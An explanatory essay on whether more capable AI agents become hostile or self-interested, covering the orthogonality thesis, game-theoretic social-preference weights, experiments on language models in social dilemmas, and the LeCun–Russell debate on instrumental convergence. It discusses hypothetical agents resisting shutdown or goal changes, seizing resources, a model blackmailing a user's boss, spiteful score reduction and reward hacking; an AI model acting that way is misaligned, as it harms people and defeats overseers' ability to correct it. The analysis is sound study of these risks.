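# Does greater intelligence make artificial agents hostile or self-interested?

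## What do intelligence, self-interest and hostility mean for an artificial agent?

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a chess program, a program that books flights, and one that writes and runs software for hours with little supervision. People disagree about how these systems will treat others as they grow more capable. Some expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself that it ought to behave well. Others expect it to put its own survival first and treat people as obstacles. Both views rely on the concepts of intelligence, self-interest and hostility, which researchers distinguish but people conflate in everyday speech.

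### Skill and goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed well-known definitions of human intelligence into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this as one of the definitions closest to consensus among researchers. It treats the agent, the environment and the goal as separate. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back observations and a reward, a number indicating how good the agent's current situation is. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

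Their own small example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether none, one or both will land heads. A right guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, because that result comes up half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes its guess. Nobody else is playing, so the game doesn't test the player's attitude to others. Because the environment determines when reward arrives, a tester can change the goal without changing the agent. A high score on such a test means the agent is good at reaching the goals it has.

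The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in much the same way. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". He deliberately keeps the definition thin, so it includes an agent that plans superbly and cares about absurd things. Derek Parfit's imaginary hedonist, for example, minds pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he prefers the prospect of agony next Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be very good at getting what he prefers.

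Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense that doesn't require wisdom or moral understanding, because that is the sense that helps predict what a system would do. The word can also be defined to require them, but then "an intelligent machine would be kind" is true by definition, and the practical worry applies instead to machines that are only very skilled, which can do just as much in the world.

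A *final goal* is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. For this machine, getting boats, cameras and electricity would be instrumental goals.

### How developers build such agents

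Two methods matter for most of the evidence. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes this as the usual way of making agents before the present generation, which is controlled by a language model instead. A *language model* is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numerical connections, that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits such systems with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science.

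A language model that only produces text affects the world through whoever reads its output. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools and permission to use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act directly on the systems they connect to.

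### Four attitudes to others

An agent shows *concern* when it wants other agents to do well for their own sake. A *hostile* agent counts another's loss as a gain and will give something up to bring it about. Self-interest and indifference fall between these and are easy to confuse, because neither gives others' outcomes any weight of their own. A *self-interested* agent pursues its own benefit, and others matter to it only as far as they affect that benefit. An *indifferent* agent may not care about its own benefit either. The sand-counter, for example, would let its owners scrap it if a better counter took over the job, while a machine whose final goal was its own survival would not.

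An agent can cause serious harm through indifference alone. If dredging the beach would make the count slightly more accurate, the sand-counter would dredge, even though this would ruin the island's hotels. It gives no weight to others' losses, so no loss to them could outweigh even a trivial gain in accuracy. The residents might well call the machine hostile, but it would not sacrifice any accuracy to hurt them, and it would leave them alone if the beach stopped being useful.

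Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, use the word *spite* for hostility in the strict sense. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes vengefulness and malice towards a particular group, but not punishing a cheat to deter the next one, although the punishment may look the same from outside. If deterrence were impossible, only the vengeful agent would still punish. They also suggest that training could produce spite if developers keep whichever agent finishes with the highest score in its group, because lowering a rival's score then works as well as raising one's own. This is a conjecture that has not yet been demonstrated in a trained agent.

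### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, can distinguish these attitudes by what agents do. Its best-known case is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, uses the following payoffs, with player A's first in each pair.

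| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so defecting is a *dominant* action, and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. Each player gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which every party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate.

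The *public goods game* extends the problem to groups. In the three-player version in *CoopEval*, the payoffs work as if each player had one unit and could either keep it or put it into a common pot, which grows by half and is split equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 1.5. If one player keeps the unit while the other two contribute, that player ends with 2 and the others with 1 each. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 1. A contributed unit returns only half a unit to its owner, so keeping it is dominant here too when the game is played once. Repeated play can change the calculation because players can respond to one another's past choices.

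### One weight, several kinds of conduct

The analysis so far assumed that each player cares only about its own payoff. To represent the other attitudes, we can have an agent value an outcome at its own payoff plus *w* times the other player's payoff. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) traces this way of representing people to the psychologists Messick and McClintock in 1968. Their general form also puts a weight on one's own payoff, and when that weight is positive, dividing by it leaves the single number *w*. A positive *w* represents concern, a negative *w* represents hostility, and a *w* of zero represents self-interest. Indifference also has a *w* of zero, but with progress towards the goal replacing the agent's own payoff.

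In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, the agent values cooperating at 2 + 2*w* and defecting at 3. If the other player defects, the agent values cooperating at 3*w* and defecting at 1 + *w*. In both cases, the agent cooperates exactly when *w* is greater than 1/2, because cooperating always lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The three-player public goods game happens to have the same threshold if the agent applies *w* to each of the others, because contributing lowers the agent's own payoff by half a unit and raises the other two players' payoffs by one unit in total.

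Next, the agent gets a chance to give up 1 so that the other player loses 3. This changes the agent's valuation by −1 − 3*w*, which is positive only when *w* is below −1/3. Three agents that can calculate equally well then behave as follows.

| Value of *w* | In the prisoner's dilemma | Offered the harmful deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximises the joint total) | cooperates | refuses, since it values the deal at −4 |
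| 0 (maximises its own payoff) | defects | refuses, since it values the deal at −1 |
| −1 (maximises its lead over the other) | defects | accepts, since it values the deal at +2 |

These match the prosocial, individualistic and competitive orientations of a psychological theory that *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) applies to the reasoning of language models, although the paper's classification uses only the first two. The selfish agent and the spiteful agent make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, so defecting in that game is not evidence of hostility. Telling them apart requires a choice like the harmful deal. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B made that kind of trade, giving up four of its own points to reduce an opponent's score, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the same fair option on every turn. One exchange with one model shows that the behaviour can occur,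 but it is little evidence of how common it is.

Games of pure conflict are even worse tests of attitude. In chess, whatever one side wins the other loses, so a result worth *x* to the agent is worth −*x* to its opponent, and the agent values it at (1 − *w*)*x*. Every agent with *w* below 1 therefore ranks the possible results in the same order, and a kind player and a malicious one of equal skill both play to win. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that pure conflict is rare both in theory and in life. It points out that the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each contain some common interest. Yet many of game-playing AI's best-known successes came in games of pure conflict, and they don't show how such a program would treat others when they had some interest in common.

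### Measuring the weight

Psychologists usually report *w* as an angle, called the *social value orientation*. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gives the standard bands: competitive below about −12 degrees, individualistic from there to 22.45, prosocial up to 57.15, and altruistic beyond that. When someone picks from allocations that lie on a circle, *w* is the tangent of the angle, so the prosocial band starts at a *w* of about 0.41. A person barely inside the prosocial band would still defect in the prisoner's dilemma above, where the threshold is 0.5.

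Most people are probably some way below that with strangers. Excluding an antisocial minority, the typical chooser in the human data of *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) valued their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's, which puts *w* near 0.11. A third of all choosers gave the other person's payoff negative weight, but a negative weight can be tiny, and Macé and colleagues describe a general wish to impose large losses on others as rare in humans. The weights also depended on whether the other person was ahead or behind, so a single *w* is a simplification even for people.

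Designers can choose *w*, the weight an artificial agent gives to others' payoffs relative to its own. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) adds a term to each agent's reward for a preferred division between itself and the rest of the group, and the agent learns to maximise the sum. For language models, an instruction in plain English may be enough. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) told three models to adopt various characters and inferred their preferences from how they played three social dilemmas. Their altruism scale runs from 0, where only the agent's own payoff counts, to 1, where only the partner's does, so equal weighting (a *w* of 1) is 0.5 on their scale. With the networks unchanged, instructions to be wholly self-directed gave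 an average estimate of 0.052, and instructions to be wholly other-directed gave 0.929.

It is much less clear what *w* a language model has when nobody assigns it a character. In the same experiments, all three models had a *w* near zero in every game, yet weighted themselves and their partners about equally in questionnaire-style choices. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a game where two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game with the larger share of a growing pot. Prosocial instructions generally made the models less likely to take the larger share. But the models' own measured orientations shifted with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. The paper concludes that these orientations are closer to a product of the task than to stable human-like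 preferences. It is therefore safest to treat a language model's *w* as a summary of its choices in a particular setting.

Good conduct is no surer a guide to *w* than bad conduct. In two of the games that Abels and colleagues used, players with almost no altruism left their partners with substantial earnings, because draining a shared resource, or letting a collective loss happen, would have cost the players themselves money. Selfish choices can equally come from poor planning. The researchers therefore estimate, jointly with the preferences, how reliably a model picks the action that its preferences favour. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, their rule makes the probability of cooperating

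1 / (1 + e^(−β(2*w* − 1))),

where 2*w* − 1 is the advantage of cooperating and β measures precision. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, whatever its *w*. An agent with *w* = 0.4 cooperates about 45% of the time at β = 1 and less than 2% of the time at β = 20. With *w* = 0.6 the same improvement takes it from 55% to 98%. Precision is only one part of intelligence, but the example is awkward for anyone who sees cooperation fall as agents improve and concludes that the agents have become more selfish. The weight may have been 0.4 all along.

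Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether more intelligence changes *w*. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, implies that it need not. The second is whether more intelligence makes the agent more dangerous even if *w* stays the same, as a sand-counter with better plans and better dredgers would be.

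## Does greater intelligence decide what an agent wants?

According to Bostrom's summary, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that a belief, even one about what would be good to do, cannot make anyone act unless some desire is also present. Someone may know that the train leaves at noon but stay home because they don't want to go anywhere. They may also believe that giving blood is good but stay home because they don't want to give it. If Hume was right, an agent could keep learning facts indefinitely, including moral facts, without gaining any new final goals.

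The orthogonality thesis similarly separates skill from final goals. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid, and can alter itself, will not stay intelligent for long.

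Bostrom also says that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, a strong enough standing desire might outweigh them. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without forming such beliefs, or engineers might build a powerful planner with nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. He offers these as ways the thesis could be true and doesn't try to show that any of them holds.

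### Armstrong's arguments

Armstrong gives a longer defence in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first points out that scientists' ethics have ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton) to atrocious (Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons unit). These examples are only suggestive because human brains are all much alike, so he goes on to argue about agents in general.

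He says the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

In pure theory this is easy to show. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that collects as much reward as possible, and its method is the same whatever the reward is for. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong then considers agents that could exist in the real world. He imagines a designer with unlimited time and intelligence who has some goal G and wants to build a practical machine that pursues G efficiently. Anyone who thinks no such machine can exist must think that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail even with a million years,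 huge resources and every reason to succeed. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe for almost any G.

His most concrete argument uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. ("Superintelligent" here means far better than people at nearly every mental task.) Before each decision, an ordinary agent with goal G could ask the oracle what would follow from each available action, then pick the action that best serves G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G, and G could be replaced without changing the oracle. So anyone who denies the thesis must hold that nobody can build an oracle. Yet any superintelligence must already be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if it lost that ability whenever the predictions served a different goal.

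The argument assumes that a system can predict that well without goals that interfere, which nobody has shown at this level of ability. Armstrong says that his case falls short of proof for agents people could actually build. He thinks it is a strong argument against *convergence*, the view that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. It is a weaker argument against the more modest view that such systems could not have some large classes of goals.

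One of his examples is an *anti-agent*, whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans, and which continues even after that agent is dead. Nothing in his arguments implies that this goal is harder to combine with intelligence than a kind one.

### Possible pairings and likely ones

We can't infer from this how often to expect each pairing of intelligence and goal. People use "orthogonality" for three different claims. To state them, we write P(*g*) for the probability that an agent has goal *g*, and P(*g* | *i*) for that probability given that its intelligence is *i*.

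| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Possibility | For nearly every *i* and *g*, an agent with both could exist |
| Independence | P(*g* given *i*) = P(*g*), so knowing an agent's intelligence does not change the odds on its goals |
| Equal likelihood | P(*g*) is the same for every goal |

Bostrom and Armstrong argue that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Bostrom adds that this claim, the orthogonality thesis, doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He also rejects the idea that all goals are equally likely, because he thinks a machine that counts sand would be easier to make than one with human-like values.

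Suppose that at every level of intelligence, 95 of every 100 agents have harmless goals. Intelligence and goals are then independent, and a very intelligent agent is very probably harmless. If only 5 in 100 had harmless goals, intelligence and goals would still be independent, but a very intelligent agent would very probably be dangerous. Independence is a much stronger claim than possibility, but even it isn't enough to determine how worried we should be.

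Different arguments about risk need different claims from this table. The claim that a superintelligence is bound to be good because it is intelligent is universal, so one possible counterexample refutes it. Arguing that there is a risk worth guarding against also requires some real chance that developers will build the counterexample. Arguing that disaster is likely requires knowing which goals actual training produces. Developers aim at particular goals, so it is a mistake to assume, as people sometimes do, that they draw one blindly from the set of all possible goals, very few of which leave room for human beings. Armstrong expects developers to aim for a narrow range of goals and treats the thesis mainly as a warning that an AI's intelligence won't ensure that it ends up with one of them. How far its goals will differ from the intended ones is an engineering question that can't be answered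 from a graph of possible minds.

### The case for moral convergence

The main philosophical argument against the thesis tries to show that a sufficiently intelligent agent would become moral. It has three premises.

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers call this *moral realism*.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which ones are true.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby moved to do it. This is *moral internalism*, and *externalists* deny it.

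Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He says that if it holds, most of his own reasoning for the orthogonality thesis fails. Without the premise about motivation, a machine built to win at Go could correctly work out that killing everyone breaks more of the Ten Commandments than sparing them, and still kill everyone because its goal is to win at Go.

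Many philosophers take the premises seriously. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

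He largely accepts that an intelligent agent could discover moral truths, since few philosophers now defend scepticism about moral knowledge. Bostrom is more cautious, suggesting that fully grasping moral facts may require some ability beyond skill at planning, and that a very capable agent might lack it.

Dung concentrates on the premise about motivation. Many internalists accept it only under some condition, such as that the person is psychologically normal or practically rational, which a machine might not meet. Many also allow that other motives can override the moral one. In either case the argument fails, because an agent may know what is right and still do something else. Dung nevertheless grants the strongest version, on which moral judgement always motivates, and argues that the argument still fails.

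Dung's argument relies on the example of the *amoralist*, a person who can write excellent ethics papers and give others sound moral advice but has no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people exist. They say that an amoralist who utters "killing is wrong" isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because the amoralist is only using the words as other people use them. This kind of internalism is a rule about what counts as a moral judgement, so we can't use it to predict what a given mind will do. A superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and Dung finds no comfort in the strong internalist's reply that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

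Defenders of convergence could object that, according to some internalists, the amoralist lacks competence with moral concepts, which a superintelligence would surely have. Dung replies that on these accounts the missing competence consists in the missing motivation, so more intelligence would not supply it. That seems right for the accounts he discusses. To rescue the argument, a defender would have to describe a kind of moral understanding that intelligence is bound to produce and that motivates whoever has it, without including the motivation in its definition.

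Even if superintelligent agents converged on the true morality, that might not protect people. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains turn matter into pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence would have reason to convert us into something that does it better. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which it gets almost the whole accessible universe and we keep the Milky Way.

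### Does moral understanding come with general ability?

A weaker objection is that intelligence and moral sensitivity tend to occur together, even if they don't have to. The philosopher Peter Railton, quoted by Dung, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on one another, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, it would be hard to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems, and a highly intelligent system would have both by default. This would make an evil superintelligence unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

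Dung illustrates the attraction of the idea with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazism, although much of the German population did. But Einstein, for example, was Jewish and needed no special moral insight to oppose Hitler. Taken together with Armstrong's list of scientists, the observation mainly shows that examples are easy to find on either side.

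In reply to Railton, Dung distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. The orthogonality thesis allows that a superintelligence could judge what one ought to do better than any human. It denies only that such an agent must care about the answer. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, knowing that this is wrong gives it no reason, given that goal, to stop. This answers anyone who infers good goals from good moral reasoning. It is less effective against the claim that training tends to produce the two together, which only evidence about how minds develop can settle.

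An agent judges any change to its final goals by the goals it already has, so it will usually have reason to reject it. In Dung's example, if my goal is for my football team to win, losing that goal would be bad for the team, since I might join the other side. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser deciding whether to care about ecosystems instead would judge the change by the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake. People do sometimes reconsider their deepest goals. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may instead be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise, or that humans may simply differ from AI systems in this respect.

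This stability has exceptions. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser facing a stronger machine that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximiser's code. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the same goal, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser rewrites itself because doing so leads to more paperclips. In a gentler case from Bostrom, an agent makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it enough to trade. Both agents change their goals to serve the goals they already had, and neither needs to discover that the new goal is morally better.

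### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, challenge a different step in the argument that AI might wipe out humanity. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that humans could not control it. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

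A machine that escapes human control needs *general* intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. Such an agent can step outside its task and ask what else matters, just as an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, or abandon the game because something more important has come up. The thesis about goals, by contrast, is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal that someone else has fixed. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence but poses no threat, because it has no notion of a world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a program that could realise it can't win if someone turns it off should be unable to think further. They imagine an improved Go program that can conclude "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" and yet supposedly can't conclude that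 some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Robbing a bank to bribe an opponent, or working out what happens if someone unplugs the program, is still reasoning about means, even though it considers more than the game. He agrees that a superintelligence could consider the thought that some things matter more than Go, but it could do so without accepting it. A more intelligent agent is *less* likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "matters" means "matters for the Go program's goal", then the claim that something matters more than winning is also false, and a superintelligent program would reject it for that reason.

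Müller and Cannon can object that this interprets "matters" in the way that suits Häggström, and he concedes this. An interpretation that doesn't depend on the agent's goal would require moral truths that also motivate the agent, so it would rely on the premises of the convergence argument. Häggström also admits that one of his replies is circular. When a colleague asked why the paperclip maximiser couldn't notice that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, he answered that a machine that switched goals for that reason had never had paperclips as its final goal. This assumes that machines can have fixed final goals, which is part of what he is defending.

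So the charge of equivocation fails logically, because having both a broad view and skill at means doesn't commit an agent to any particular goal. Müller and Cannon make a stronger point when they say that a mind able to survey its own goals *might* revise them. Häggström allows that nobody knows how often a superintelligence would reflect in this way, and that the answer may depend on its design. Müller and Cannon grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and they close by saying that they may be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

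### Values that arrive with intelligence

Two more recent objections are based on where minds come from rather than on moral truth. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things. A bitter taste, for example, is unpleasant and also signals that a berry may be poisonous. He says that without values to pick out what is relevant, an intelligent agent would have too many possibilities to consider. Even chess, which is far simpler than life, offers about 30 moves at each of about 60 turns. That makes 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible games, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

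Heylighen argues that language models avoid this explosion because they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and human writing is full of human values. A model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". A model asked to design a paperclip factory will not propose human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such systems. He adds that they have no evolved drive to dominate, since natural selection never made them compete for food or mates.

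This is a good reason to doubt that developers draw goals at random, since training on human text plainly favours some values over others. It is a weaker reason to think that skill and values can't vary independently. Chess programs pursue the single goal of winning and beat every human, even though they don't examine every game either. Heylighen would reply that chess is a closed world, but then the difficulty comes from the openness of the real world, which affects agents with kind goals as well. Abels and colleagues also changed the same networks' altruism with a written instruction alone. Heylighen himself warns that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, though he hopes further training will prevent this.

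Reinforcement learning makes it look even easier to separate intelligence from goals. Dung points out that developers specify the reward from outside, and that the same methods can train a system to excel at almost any reward that isn't too rare. Game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly because circling scored points, though no player would recognise that as the aim of the game. Dung leaves open whether training on any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. The analogy between rewards and goals is also imperfect, because a reward shapes a system during training, but the trained system may pursue something else.

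The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws on the philosopher Nick Land and makes a much bleaker prediction than Heylighen's. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence brings no kindness, but it denies that a petty goal would survive prolonged self-improvement and competition. As the maximiser learns more physics, it has to keep translating its everyday idea of a paperclip into new terms. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make it more effective. Rivals that value intelligence and keeping options open for their own sake have neither problem and should win. The essay argues that means "harden into ends", as when evolution turned a local urge to explore into astronomy.

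Translation may take very little effort, however, for an agent clever enough to compete, and the essay doesn't estimate how much. One reader objected that ants flourish without much intelligence, and that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The essay treats early victory as the most serious difficulty. An agent with a silly goal might get far enough ahead to suppress all its rivals, leaving little competition for selection to act on. The essay also lists results that would count against its argument, such as finding that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes.

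Both objections assume that selection determines an agent's goals, although one predicts decent machines and the other ruthless ones. Users do the selecting in Heylighen's account, by keeping whatever models are useful to them, while in the essay selection comes from competition with rivals that take whatever they can. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, describes an agent's changing goals as a path that may settle at some resting point. Under the orthogonality thesis almost any goal can be a resting point, and under moral convergence only one can. If selection leaves only a few, developers have less freedom to choose an agent's goals than Bostrom supposed, and much depends on the goals the agent starts with and what it has to compete with.

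### No presumption of kindness or of malice

People usually cite the orthogonality thesis against optimists, but it applies equally to anyone who expects a machine to turn on humanity *because* it has become intelligent. Resentment of one's makers, desire for status and pleasure in a rival's defeat are final goals or depend on them, and under the thesis, intelligence has no more tendency to produce these than to produce compassion. Bostrom warns against projecting such human motives onto machines. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that old science-fiction covers showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, as though insects would find women attractive. Bostrom says an artificial mind need not care at all about reputation, loyalty to a group or punishing free-riders.

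Learning that an agent is highly intelligent is not by itself a reason to change an estimate of *w*, the weight it gives to others' payoffs, though learning about its origins may be an excellent reason. A model that learned from human text, one that survived a contest with other programs, and one that a malicious owner instructed could be equally intelligent, but it would be reasonable to expect different conduct from each. Armstrong advises finding out directly what an agent's goals are.

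## Would a capable agent threaten others whatever its goal?

In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to rule. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain status and leave offspring. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that grows out of it. They add that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

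The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that a machine can be dangerous without such a drive. In a Facebook exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a robot with no hatred, ambition or fear of death, whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A nearby human will switch the robot off with probability *p* unless the robot first presses a button that switches off the human. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and with probability 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button whenever *p* is above zero.

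Zador objected that people would retaliate. If pressing leads to retaliation that stops the robot with probability *q*, the robot presses only when *q* is smaller than *p*. He added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could instead put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that his conclusion applied to the case as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

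The example also assumes that the robot gives no weight to the human's payoff. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and pressing the button lowers the human's payoff by 1,000. If the robot gives that payoff a weight of *w*, pressing changes the robot's valuation by *p* − 1,000*w*. Since *p* can't exceed 1, any *w* above 0.001 stops it from pressing, so a little concern is enough when the harm is this much larger than the gain. But designers would have to instil that concern for everything people care about, and Richard Mallah, another participant, pointed out that there are too many caveats to write each one into the robot's objective.

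LeCun thought the argument would matter only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them idiotic objectives without safeguards. He said a robot sent to fetch coffee would stop trying to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that competent designers would build safeguards into its objective and make sure they could add more later. He also argued that every machine is physically vulnerable, just as people are vulnerable to viruses that have no intelligence. If all else failed, he thought, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

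An agent can rarely be certain that it has finished, which weakens the point about delivered coffee. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can recount them, test them against the specification and gather more resources for further tests. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps checking unless doing so has a drawback or it has something better to do. Adding safeguards later is also difficult, because an agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has.

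LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that competent people do put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun thought it showed that they notice and correct the mistake. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who tried to summarise the debate, thought they disagreed about whether people can get a machine's values close enough to their own. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and Russell would not. LeCun also said that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous, which is harder to defend now.

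### Goals that help with almost any other goal

Russell's robot illustrates *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* traces the claim to Bostrom and to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced systems would tend to preserve themselves and their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro called these "basic drives", meaning tendencies a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because filing helps them with nearly everything else they want to do.

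His own list has five goals, each with exceptions.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal | Software can copy itself, so losing one copy may not matter |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with other goals would work on those instead | Others may deal only with an agent that changes its goals |
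| Better thinking | The agent makes better decisions | Thinking has costs, and the agent may have good advisers |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same inputs | Development may cost more than it returns |
| More resources | Almost any project needs matter and energy | Rivals may already hold them |

The sea squirt is a natural example of the third exception. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

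Bostrom illustrates how this list could lead to a threat by imagining a superintelligent agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It could calculate more digits with more computers, so it has reason to acquire resources without limit. People are made of matter the agent could use, and they might also interfere. The agent could behave well for as long as doing so produced more digits, but if it came to expect more digits from a world without people, it would turn on them at once. It would still not be hostile in the strict sense, because it would not accept fewer digits in order to hurt anyone.

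Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, identifies three claims in arguments that capable agents would threaten others whatever their goals: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow makes a similar point that doesn't depend on good character. He says being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much of his time and might not work.

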